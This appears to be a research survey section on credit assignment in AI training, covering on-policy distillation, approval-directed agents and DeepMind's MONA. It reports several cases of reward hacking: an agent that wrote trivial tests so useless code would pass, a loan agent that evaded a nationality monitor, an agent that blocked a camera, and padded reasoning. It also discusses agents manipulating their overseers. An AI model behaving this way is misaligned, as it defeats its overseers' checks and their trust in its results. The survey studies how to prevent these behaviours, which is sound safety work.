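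Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, restore some of the credit by adding the average of all later rewards to each token's own reward. They use an average because a sum depends on the length of the answer.

A discount factor of zero is therefore mainly a way to keep training stable. The lack of steering is a side effect, and a developer who finds a less noisy estimate has a reason to restore the steering.

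### Grades that weaken along the text

The teacher has to grade text that it would not have written, and the longer the student writes, the less familiar the text becomes. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo et al., 2026) measured the effect by cutting off a student's answers at different points and letting the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000.

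They also trained the same student with different limits on answer length. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens worked best. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable late on. In the longest runs, the student's choices first became erratic at the end of its answers, and the problem then spread toward the beginning.

*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found the same decline with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The teacher's next-token predictions grew less confident as the student's text got longer, but stayed much more confident on text the teacher had written. A teacher that rates many tokens about equally gives the student little guidance. A student that copies such a teacher also spreads probability over many tokens, which fits the erratic endings Li and colleagues observed.

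As a remedy, Liu and colleagues add a reward for tokens that leave the teacher more confident about the next one. For a 7-billion-parameter student, this reward raised average accuracy on six mathematics and programming benchmarks by 2.6 points, and accuracy on the 2026 AIME by 4.9 points with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. It also restores one step of the steering that a discount factor of zero removes, because the student now gets credit for moving to text that the teacher can predict confidently.

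### Unstable grades

The simple version of the method compares the two models at each step only on the token the student wrote. Fu and colleagues found that most of these tokens got negative rewards, so learning depended heavily on the few with positive rewards, some of which were filler words.

Differences in how the models split text into tokens caused further errors. A student might write the marker that opens its reasoning as three tokens, while the teacher would split the same characters differently. The teacher then gives the student's first token a low probability, even though the marker is the same.

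With a 7-billion-parameter student, the simple method averaged 36.4% on five mathematics benchmarks. Ignoring the troublesome markers raised this to 40.7%. Comparing the models on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, instead of only the token the student wrote, gave 41.7%. Ignoring the markers was thus enough for most of the gain, but the student still scored far below its teacher's 56.0%. Li and colleagues found that single-token grades worked about as well as grades on many tokens when the student and teacher were closely related, so the instability may come largely from mismatched pairs.

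The reward also has no lower limit. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the reward is −13.1, enough for one token to dominate an update. Xie and colleagues replace the teacher with a mixture, such as 10% teacher and 90% current student. The reward then can't fall below log 0.9, or about −0.105. The mixture moves toward the teacher as the student improves.

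An 8-billion-parameter base model trained with the full method scored 50.4% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 24.6% with standard on-policy distillation and 32.9% with the better of two reinforcement learning methods. Standard distillation did worse than reinforcement learning here, the reverse of the Qwen3 result. One possible reason is that the Qwen3 team had first trained its student on teacher-written text.

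### Teachers that a student can't learn from

A stronger teacher doesn't always help. Li and colleagues trained the smallest of R1's students, with 1.5 billion parameters, using two teachers. The first was the same model after further reinforcement learning, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap to it. The second, R1's 7-billion-parameter student, scored slightly higher than the first, but the smaller model learned nothing useful from it.

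They propose two conditions for success. First, the student and teacher should reason in similar ways, which shows up as overlap between their most likely next tokens. Second, the teacher must have abilities beyond what the student's training has already covered. A larger model trained on the same data can score higher than the student without meeting the second condition.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern across seven pairs, including these:

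| Student | Teacher | Largest fall in loss | Accuracy gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Same model after reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion | 40.5% | 13.0% |
| R1's student, 1.5 billion | Same model after reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 70.7% |
| R1's student, 1.5 billion | R1's student, 7 billion | 34.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 65.1% | 47.5% |

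With larger teachers, the loss soon stopped falling even though the student and teacher still disagreed. In the runs the researchers examined, a measure of the learning signal dropped about tenfold while more than 60% of the loss remained. They don't know why. The student may be unable to match the teacher, as after opening B, or it may be able to but not learn how. Training can still help when the loss plateaus, since the student in the last row gained 22.8 points, more than any other.

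The two studies report different results for the same remedy. Li and colleagues first trained their student on 200,000 teacher-written answers, which helped it throughout the later distillation. Zhao and colleagues tried the same approach on two pairs and found no improvement in final accuracy.

### Is reverse KL "unhackable"?

Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low divergence always corresponds to behaviour that is probable under the teacher. The student can bring the divergence to zero only by behaving like the teacher, whereas an ordinary reward model can give a high score to nonsense that nobody anticipated.

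The teacher's grades may not match what the developer wants, however. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that these rewards do not measure whether an answer is true. Li and colleagues showed how much this can matter by swapping the roles in their experiment, so that the model with further reinforcement learning became the student and its earlier version became the teacher. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained from reinforcement learning. The result was nearly the same when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student did at the start.

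Thinking Machines Lab used the same kind of backward step to recover most of a lost skill. Training on company documents had lowered a model's instruction-following score from 85% to 79%, and distillation from the original model raised it to 83%. Both students moved toward their teachers, and nothing in the loss distinguished lost skills from new ones.

The guarantee also weakens when the divergence can't reach zero. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a student that learns from several teachers at once. This includes the common case of a single teacher plus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because the starting model then counts as a second teacher.

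In their example, an expert with 90% of the weight chooses the correct first token 99% of the time. After a correct start, it chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 at every step. After a wrong start, it chooses at random. The other teacher always chooses at random. The best student under each version of the loss would choose the correct first token this often:

| Length of answer in tokens | Full credit | Discount factor 0 |
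|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 40 | 85% | 98% |
| 68 | 49% | 98% |
| 100 | 11% | 98% |

The teachers disagree after a correct start, so no student can match both, and the loss is at least 0.0625 per token. After a wrong start they agree, and the student can match them with zero loss. This repeats the example of A and B, except that the easy opening is now the wrong one. Di and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen in long enough answers, however little weight the uninformative teacher has. The reversal comes from the continuation term, which a discount factor of zero leaves out.

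A discount factor of zero does not protect against a teacher that grades unfamiliar text unreliably. Fu and colleagues describe a student that kept reasoning after it had found an answer, repeated the word "wait", and eventually produced garbled text. The teacher often gave these tokens a high probability. Once a text has repeated a word many times, another repetition is likely, so the loss barely penalizes it.

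*Muted Distillation* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder form of this in agents that answer questions about US Treasury documents. Training a 4-billion-parameter student with a 397-billion-parameter teacher raised the student's accuracy from 13.2% to 35.0%, but also lengthened its output from 24,400 to 36,000 tokens per task, while the teacher needed only 19,900. Nearly all the extra reasoning was tokens the two models already agreed on, so the loss did nothing to discourage them. The teacher also became about twice as likely to continue with words such as "wait" and "actually" when given part of the student's reasoning.

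The teacher also graded actions more leniently when it had the reasoning in its context. Over the first eight tokens after the reasoning ended, the average divergence was 0.10 with the reasoning and 0.35 without it. Zhang and colleagues therefore hid the reasoning from the teacher and graded only what came after it. Accuracy rose to 37.7%, and output fell to 15,600 tokens. On spreadsheet tasks, accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 55.5% for the standard method, and output was less than half as long. Part of the higher divergence may come from the teacher lacking information that the student had, but the students trained on these stricter grades did better on both tasks.

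## An overseer's far-sighted approval

A teacher model grades each token by how likely it would have been to write that token. An overseer, which can be a person or an AI system, can instead rate how useful an action looks for the future, even if the overseer would never have thought of it. In 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose their actions based on such ratings. At each step, the agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer thought about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating.

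A goal-directed agent with a parcel to post chooses whatever method it predicts will get the parcel posted, including methods its owner never considered. An approval-directed agent sets off for the post office because its overseer would approve of setting off. Both may take the same route, but the approval-directed agent's plan has to make sense to the overseer.

Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage this way. If an apathetic overseer rates actions superficially, the result is a half-hearted agent rather than one that pursues a distorted goal and hides the problem. The overseer also doesn't have to judge the whole future. A human overseer could start with a weak agent, and the two could become more capable together. The drawback is that a decision has to look good to both the overseer and the agent. In chess, such an agent plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not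 be the best ones.

The ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and expects the overseer to know whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a needless detour 0.995, the detour's expected rating is slightly above 0.995, compared with 0.99 for crossing, so the agent takes the detour.

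Christiano also argued that such an agent would not try to influence its overseer. Suppose the overseer would rate action X at 0.5 and action Y at 0.6, but taking X would make the overseer add 0.2 to every rating. An agent that maximizes the rating it receives would take X and get 0.7. An approval-directed agent compares both actions under the same set of ratings. Y's rating is 0.1 higher with or without the increase, so the agent takes Y. This works only if the overseer is also willing to rate actions the agent didn't take.

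### MONA's objective

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed a related training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), to prevent multi-step reward hacking. In this kind of hacking, an agent gets a high return through an undesired plan of two or more steps, none of which is enough alone. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and correcting the reward, but MONA is meant to prevent plans that nobody would notice.

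In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a with the highest

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward from the task, and r_A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The discount factor is zero, and the overseer must not base the approval on what the action led to.

The overseer's predictions can assume imperfect play. In the two-step game, suppose the overseer bases them on the careless teacher, who takes the 1 point in one game out of five. A clone would do the same. But the teacher always collects the 10 points after waiting, so the overseer gives waiting an approval of 10, and a MONA agent waits every time. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent with exact predictions of an expert's return never does worse than the expert. Acting on these predictions is one round of policy iteration, so MONA can surpass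 the person whose play it relies on.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

The main theorem uses a causal influence diagram, which has an arrow from each quantity to the ones it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control a quantity if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that quantity, to something it is rewarded for.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a path leads from the current action to the current state, then to each later state and its reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. In MONA, only the current immediate reward and the current approval count toward an action's score. The agent has an incentive to control these two rewards and the current state, but no later state or reward, so it gains nothing by preparing a hack to finish at a later step.

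The theorem does not rule out single-step hacks or remove the agent's incentive to control its current approval, including by manipulating the rater. A MONA agent learns from the rating it receives, so if taking action X raises that rating from 0.5 to 0.7, training favours X.

A multi-step hack could also happen by accident, if its first step happens to look good on its own. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gets 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91. Because results don't always move in one direction as the horizon grows, they could not prove that short-sighted training rules out a whole class of hacks. They consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than ones an agent searches for, since plans that look good for a long time but are actually bad are hard to find by luck.

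Finally, the theorem describes what the training rewards, which may differ from what a network has learned. A model that learned elsewhere to scheme over the long term could still do so.

### Writing the tests before the code

In the two experiments with language models, both training methods used the same rewards. They differed only in whether the reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

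In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. A second model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. Gemini then wrote code and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the code passed, with a small penalty for long code. The researchers told Gemini to act like a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to leave much room for improvement.

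The test-writing reward counted a tenth as much as the coding reward. Suppose that varied tests and trivial tests both get a quality score of 0.9, and that the agent's code passes 70% of the varied tests and all of the trivial ones. Over both steps, the return is 0.09 + 0.70 = 0.79 with varied tests and 0.09 + 1 = 1.09 with trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore favours trivial tests, whereas in MONA writing the tests earns 0.09 either way.

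The agent with ordinary training had found this hack after about 500 steps. When a problem asked for code to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list.

Across ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more measured reward, but MONA did better on high-quality tests that the agents never saw. Both agents tried the hack during training, so MONA's advantage did not come from its agent failing to discover it. A single-step hack remained possible, because an agent could write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer.

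In the second experiment, the agent summarized a loan application and then made a decision using only the summary, while a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. Ordinary training produced an agent that evaded the monitor and used nationality anyway, but MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

Two-step tasks can't show what happens at horizons between MONA's single step and a whole episode. To test those horizons, Farquhar and colleagues used a small simulated grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. The agent is supposed to push one box into the hole. It earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can hack the task by first pushing a box in front of the camera, which lets it get both boxes into the hole. An intended solution that takes 10 steps earns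 0.90, while a hack that takes 25 steps earns 1.75.

The researchers based the approval on the best policy for a corrected reward, which subtracts a point for every box after the first. They calculated this policy's expected reward from each state onward and used the result as approval, sometimes adding random noise. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized, from one (MONA) to the full 50 (ordinary reinforcement learning).

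With exact approval, the one-step agent did what was intended. As the horizon grew, the agent became more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. This is probably because a wasted move often loses only a few hundredths of a point, which noise easily hides, while a longer horizon lets the agent take the real reward for the box into account. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking.

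Without approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval, so poor approval can be worse than none.

The safe horizon also depended on the hack. In another version, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could optimize without learning to block the camera. That is encouraging, but a developer who doesn't know what the hack is can't know how many steps it takes.

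The researchers also started a neural network from a policy that always blocked the camera, to separate the effect of what the training rewards from the effect of what the agent happens to try. Training with MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch.

The approval in these experiments was unusually good because the researchers knew the correct reward and could calculate the best policy for it. The results show that short-sighted optimization can stop a hack when such approval is available, but they don't show how to get that approval for a task nobody fully understands.

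### Approval that depends on outcomes

One way to get approval without relying on anyone's predictions is to let events play out and see how well they go. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a model that stayed fixed during training read it and made the decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the summary.

The agent could no longer prepare anything for its own later step, because a separate, frozen model took that step. The agent still learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality. The frozen model responded consistently to summaries, so training could find the ones that produced the rewarded decision.

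In the theorem's terms, the approval restored a path from the agent's action, through a later decision, to the agent's reward. The approval was also an action value, the expected return if the frozen model makes the next choice. Because that return came from a flawed reward that favoured using nationality, an agent with a discount factor of zero could learn the hack directly from its one-step target, and the hack now needed only one step from the agent instead of two.

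The researchers describe six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the overseer produces the rating | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the overseer would finish the task after this action | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching it continue | The overseer may misjudge the action |
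| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and judges the result | The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning |
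| Lets the agent finish the task for real and does the same calculations as reinforcement learning | The method is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and they classify the approval in their main experiments this way. The frozen-model experiment resembles the fourth option. The learner's discount factor is zero in every row, so the method's safety depends on how the overseer produces the ratings.

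### Learning the overseer

An overseer may itself be a trained model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this on the camera task by training two simple classifiers on sampled episodes. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would lead to hacking. The agent's reward was the first probability minus the second.

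| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from reference data the MONA team released, so they confirm the published contrast but are not an independent replication of the training.

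The last row is harder to interpret. In 88% of episodes, the agent neither hacked nor did what was intended. Its average return was −0.36, not far above the −0.5 that an agent gets for wandering until time runs out. One possible reason for the absence of hacking, according to Heath, is that an agent that can barely push one box into the hole is unlikely to manage the longer sequence that blocks the camera. The experiments used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, mostly with a single run for each setting. With a million steps, the agent might learn either the intended task or the hack.

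The learned overseer also needed episodes in which someone had identified the hack. Spotting one is easy in a grid with a camera, but MONA is intended for hacks that people can't recognize.

### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

Five years before MONA, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that short-sighted training had a major drawback and no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, later MONA's senior author, replied, and the two agreed that short-sighted training need not produce short-sighted reasoning, since an agent may have to think far ahead to work out what its overseer will approve of. They also agreed that approval scores can be converted into an equivalent long-run reward, though Shah saw no reason to make training harder by doing so.

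Ngo's first objection was that predicting consequences is hard. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people only have to recognize a good outcome, and training finds the actions that lead to it. A supervisor who rates each action in advance must understand why it will work. It is easier to judge a speech after hearing the audience's reaction, or a business idea after somebody has tried it. Ngo thought such a supervisor might need to be much more intelligent than the agent.

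Shah replied that somebody has to make the prediction, because nobody can wait a hundred years to rate an action. By default the agent would make it, but people can't yet trust an agent to choose what they would consider good. Shah suggested addressing the problem of intelligence by strengthening the overseer, for example by having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. An agent could then be more capable than any person but still less capable than its overseer.

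The programming experiment gives Shah some support, because an overseer that ignored how well the tests covered the problem was still good enough. But the problems were short, and the agent could also learn from the reward for its code. For a plan that takes months, the agent would have to rely much more on the overseer's approval.

### Looking at the whole episode first

Shah also suggested reducing this drawback by having the supervisor watch the whole episode before rating each action. The training would still be short-sighted in one sense, because the learner would not pass any credit back from later steps.

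Ngo objected that the supervisor would then pass the credit back to earlier actions instead. Suppose an agent takes ten actions that together convince the supervisor that the eleventh state is wonderful. A supervisor who watches to the end before rating the actions will approve of all ten. Training then reinforces the manipulation just as it would if the eleventh state had earned a high reward. Ngo came to call this approach "semi-myopia". It is easier for the supervisor than rating in advance, but more open to manipulation.

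Shah accepted that if the worry is manipulation over some number of actions, the supervisor should not wait that many actions before rating them. MONA applies the same principle by ruling out approval based on observed outcomes, and the frozen-model experiment is good evidence for doing so. Shah has since suggested a middle option, in which the overseer of a computer-using agent could see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This would catch simple errors without showing the overseer the outcome of a long plan.

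### Small errors in approval and in reward

Shah's main argument for short-sighted training was that a small error in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, while a small error in approval probably won't. In one well-known case, an agent rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to go in circles to collect more of them. A person rating its actions would not have approved of the circling.

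Whether this is right depends on where the error is. Suppose a robot can finish a job now for 5 points or wait, and the discount factor is 0.99. Waiting one step and then finishing is worth 4.95. If a faulty reward adds 0.1 points for each step of waiting, then waiting forever is worth 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, and the robot never finishes. If an overseer instead overrates waiting by 0.1, its approval for waiting is 5.05, which is more than the 5 for finishing, so the robot again never finishes and the two errors are equally harmful here.

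Now suppose the error is in a distant storeroom, where a faulty sensor gives 20 points for going in. Ordinary reinforcement learning can train the robot to go there from anywhere in the building, because every step toward the room gets credit for those points. If an overseer instead overrates entering the room by 20 points but rates all other actions correctly, the robot goes in only if it is already at the door.

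Ngo answered that an overseer's errors would spread from one judgment to others. An overseer who wrongly believes that the storeroom is valuable will also approve of walking toward it. Similarly, an overseer who approves of whatever is likely to bring in more berries will approve of gaining power if more power would bring in more berries. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo thought that a person assigning rewards could penalize the same behavior.

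Ngo also described how an agent could manipulate a supervisor who never sees the later steps. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to imagine the rest of the book. If they imagine it in enough detail, the propaganda may influence them. If they imagine it in less detail, they also can't properly rate other plans that depend on details, such as a rocket design in which every bolt matters.

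By the end, Shah and Ngo agreed on where they differed. Shah thought people can often rate an action without estimating its consequences, because they mostly rely on learned habits and rules. For example, most people reject killing one person to use their organs to save five others, and Shah doubted that they predict the results first. Ngo thought habits would be little help in judging the new strategies a highly capable agent would find, so a supervisor would have to predict outcomes. Shah agreed that this was true for an agent more intelligent than its overseer, but hoped to keep the overseer more intelligent than the agent.

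MONA's experiments don't settle this disagreement. In the camera task, approval was a prediction of future reward, as Ngo expected approval to be, and it worked because it predicted the correct reward. The test ratings were closer to what Shah had in mind, since the rater checked each test against a standard, regardless of what the agent would do with it.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol first looked like a blunder to top players, but after the game they recognized it as brilliant. An overseer rating the move in advance would probably have disapproved. Farquhar and colleagues therefore think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to learn such a move.

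In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly and a move that wins more games is a better move. For most tasks, though, the reward is only an approximation. If an agent earns a high reward in a way that nobody understands, it may have discovered something new, or it may have reached an unfamiliar situation where the reward is wrong. People may not be able to tell which, so MONA gives up the discoveries to avoid the errors.

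In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend this trade for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking in them. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

Some of the lost discoveries can be recovered if the agent explains an action before the overseer rates it. People can often judge a plan they could not have found themselves, so a good explanation might have persuaded an overseer to approve move 37. But the agent would also learn which explanations earn high ratings, and some of those may be persuasive arguments for bad moves. The researchers warn that explanations can make single-step hacking more likely.

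## When far-sighted ratings are optimized over the long run

MONA combines an overseer's far-sighted approval with a discount factor of zero. A developer might keep the same ratings but raise the discount factor, hoping for an agent that plans better. But each rating already accounts for an action's future consequences, so adding the ratings of later steps counts those consequences again.

In a modified version of the two-step game, a player who has waited once can either collect the 10 points or wait again for nothing, as often as they like. At a discount factor of 0.9, collecting has an action value of 10 and waiting again has 9. A learner that takes the higher-rated action at each step collects the points. But a learner that treats these values as rewards and adds them up with the same discount factor can get 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 90 by waiting forever, so it never collects. It would still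 never collect if it added up the same values with a discount factor of only 0.11.

The ratings are correct, and maximizing them one step at a time selects the action with the best future. Maximizing their sum instead favours spending as many steps as possible in positions that have a good future.

### A stepping stone that becomes the destination

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this mistake conflating reward and value. They study it in an example with three states:

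- The common state has a reward of 0. At each step, an agent that tries to leave has a small chance of reaching the stepping stone.
- The stepping stone has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the goal.
- The goal has a large reward, M. From there the agent always returns to the common state.

The aim is the highest average reward per step. Let M be 20 and the chance of leaving the common state 1%. An agent that always tries to move on spends about 100 steps in the common state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal, so it earns 19 points about every 102 steps.

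Now suppose a designer regards the stepping stone as progress and changes its reward from −1 to M/20, which is 1.

| Policy | Average reward with the credit | True average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always try to move on | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Never leave the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stay on the stepping stone | 1 | −1 |

With the credit, the best policy is to stay on the stepping stone forever, which is the worst possible policy under the true reward. One visit to the goal still earns 20 times as much as one step on the stone, but it sends the agent back, and the agent then earns nothing for about 100 steps.

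Marklund and colleagues prove a condition which implies that a credit of 1 has this effect whenever the chance of leaving the common state is below 1 in 19. If that chance is 1%, a credit of 0.2 is enough.

A one-step learner could use the same numbers safely if it rated each action by the state the action leads to. On the stepping stone, it would compare 20 for moving on with 1 for staying, and move on. Potential-based shaping is also safe, because it subtracts the credit when the agent leaves the stone and adds no extra credit for staying.

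The paper's main theorem is about rewards that mix the true reward with the value function. (The task never ends, so value here means expected reward above the long-run average.) No matter how small the share of value is, staying on the stone becomes optimal if M is large enough and the chance of leaving the common state is small enough. With the numbers above, a share of just over 6% is enough.

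The theorem covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit high-reward states but can linger in states with high value and low reward.

### How preference learning can recover value

Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices between two short clips of behaviour. The standard method assumes that people add up the reward within each clip and tend to choose the clip with the higher total. But people also think about what will happen next. A chess player may prefer the clip that ends with a winning attack, even though nobody has won yet.

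Marklund and colleagues prove that the standard method can then learn value instead of reward. In their proof, each clip is a single step and both clips start in the same state. The starting state's reward counts equally for both, so a person's choice depends only on the values of the two end states. The method attributes the whole difference between those values to reward.

In the three-state example, the goal's value is only 1.19 higher than the stepping stone's, because an agent on the stone is one step from the goal. A person who compares staying with moving on would choose moving on about 77% of the time. The method therefore assigns the goal a reward 1.19 higher than the stone's, although the true difference is 21. If the common state is set to 0, the learned rewards are 18.6 for the stone and 19.8 for the goal, and an agent that adds them up stays on the stone.

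The proof has several conditions:

- The method has unlimited comparisons, and these link all the states, directly or through other states.
- People's choices vary according to the usual logistic formula, applied to reward plus anticipated value.
- The learned reward depends only on the state.

The trap also requires people's estimates of value to be correct. If they are, and the chance of leaving the common state is 1%, the agent gets stuck for any M above about 1.01. This covers nearly every case in which the goal is worth pursuing, since that requires M to be above 1. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value, which can still cause the problem.

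Something similar happened in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play it using a learned reward, which was high as the agent climbed. The agent then stayed at the top rung, where it could collect reward indefinitely, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game. This fits the theory well, but other errors in the learned reward could have contributed.

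### Advantages in place of rewards

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) propose instead that people choose between clips by judging how far the decisions in each fall short of the best ones. Suppose every step scores −1, and one clip shows two steps toward the destination while the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips total −2, but most people would prefer the first.

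If people choose this way, the standard method learns the optimal advantage. This account and the one based on anticipated value predict the same choices when both clips start in the same state, people's beliefs are correct, and actions have predictable results. The predictions differ when the starting states differ, because an advantage doesn't include the value of the starting state.

Exact advantages are much safer to add up than values. In the waiting game, collecting has an advantage of 0 and waiting again has an advantage of −1, so waiting forever gains nothing. The best action in every state has an advantage of exactly 0, so no sequence of actions can total more than 0. Taking the best action at every step achieves this maximum at any discount factor. The agent can therefore take the highest-rated action each time, as it can with optimal action values.

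Learned advantages are less reliable, because comparisons between clips of equal length don't determine where zero is. Adding 2 to every advantage raises both clips' totals equally and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Collecting might then be rated 2 and waiting 1. A one-step learner still collects, but a learner that sums the ratings without discounting waits forever.

A shift in the other direction makes an agent end the episode too early. Suppose the way out of a maze takes ten correct steps, each with an advantage of 0, and jumping into a pit at the start ends the episode with an advantage of −5. If every advantage is 2 too low, the correct route totals −20 and the pit −7, so the agent jumps into the pit.

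Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. They compared taking the highest-rated action at each step with treating the ratings as rewards and optimizing their sum. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted the better method from the highest total rating around any loop, a path that returns to its starting point. An agent that optimizes the sum never finishes if that total is positive, and heads for an ending if it is negative, even where continuing would be better.

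When the researchers shifted the ratings so that the best action in each state was rated exactly 0, the difference between the methods disappeared. In a separate set of 100 grids, reinforcement learning was faster with learned advantages than with the true reward, since the advantages show immediately which action is best. So treating advantages as rewards was often harmless here and sometimes useful. But the researchers don't know what determines the loop totals, and they warn designers not to rely on them.

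### Chat models as a one-step problem

Knox and colleagues apply the same reasoning to chat models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2. Raters compare responses, a model learns to score them, and training then raises the score of each response separately. Each response counts as one step, even if it is hundreds of tokens long, and gets no credit for later turns in the conversation.

Ignoring the rest of the conversation is hard to justify if the score is a reward. But if the score is an advantage, the rater has already considered where the response leads, so the highest-scoring response is the right choice at any discount factor. The paper's interpretation would explain why ignoring later turns has worked so well even though it seems arbitrary, but the paper does not test this on language models.

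It would also make adding up the same scores over whole conversations risky. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Early in treatment, getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a good sign, so a reward learned from therapists' choices may give it a positive score. Because cured patients stop coming, the system could get more total reward by repeating one-minute exercises than by curing patients.

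### Adding up scores in mathematical reasoning

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test on language models in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a model to score each step of a mathematical solution. For the training labels, they sampled eight continuations from each step and marked the step correct if any of them reached the right answer, so the scores were estimates of future success. They then added these scores to a reward for a correct final answer and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the total.

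| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus the sum of step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer plus differences between step scores | 30.7% |

When trained on the sum, the model learned to pad its solutions with empty steps, some only a word long. One solution reached a total of 146. The 11.2% comes from early in training, before performance fell further.

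The remedy in the last row subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. Adding up these differences from any step onward cancels the later scores and leaves only that step's own score. In effect, this returns to using each score once, while the reward for a correct answer still applies to the whole solution. The remedy prevented the collapse but barely improved on the correct-answer reward alone. Also capping high scores raised accuracy to 31.4%.

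Double counting may not explain the whole collapse, because any positive score for each step rewards length. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of whether each step was correct, not estimates of future success. Adding up these ratings also made training collapse, as the model learned to write preliminary thoughts without solving the problem. Crediting each step with the lowest rating from that step onward avoided the collapse.

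Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step scores should be advantages. A step that only restates the question gets a high score based on value, because a strong solver can still finish the solution, but its advantage is zero because it achieved nothing. They trained models on the final result plus each step's advantage, which they estimated using a solver other than the model being trained. In their update, a step gets credit for its own advantage but not for those of later steps. Compared with training on results alone, accuracy rose by more than 6% and learning needed about a fifth to a sixth as many samples.

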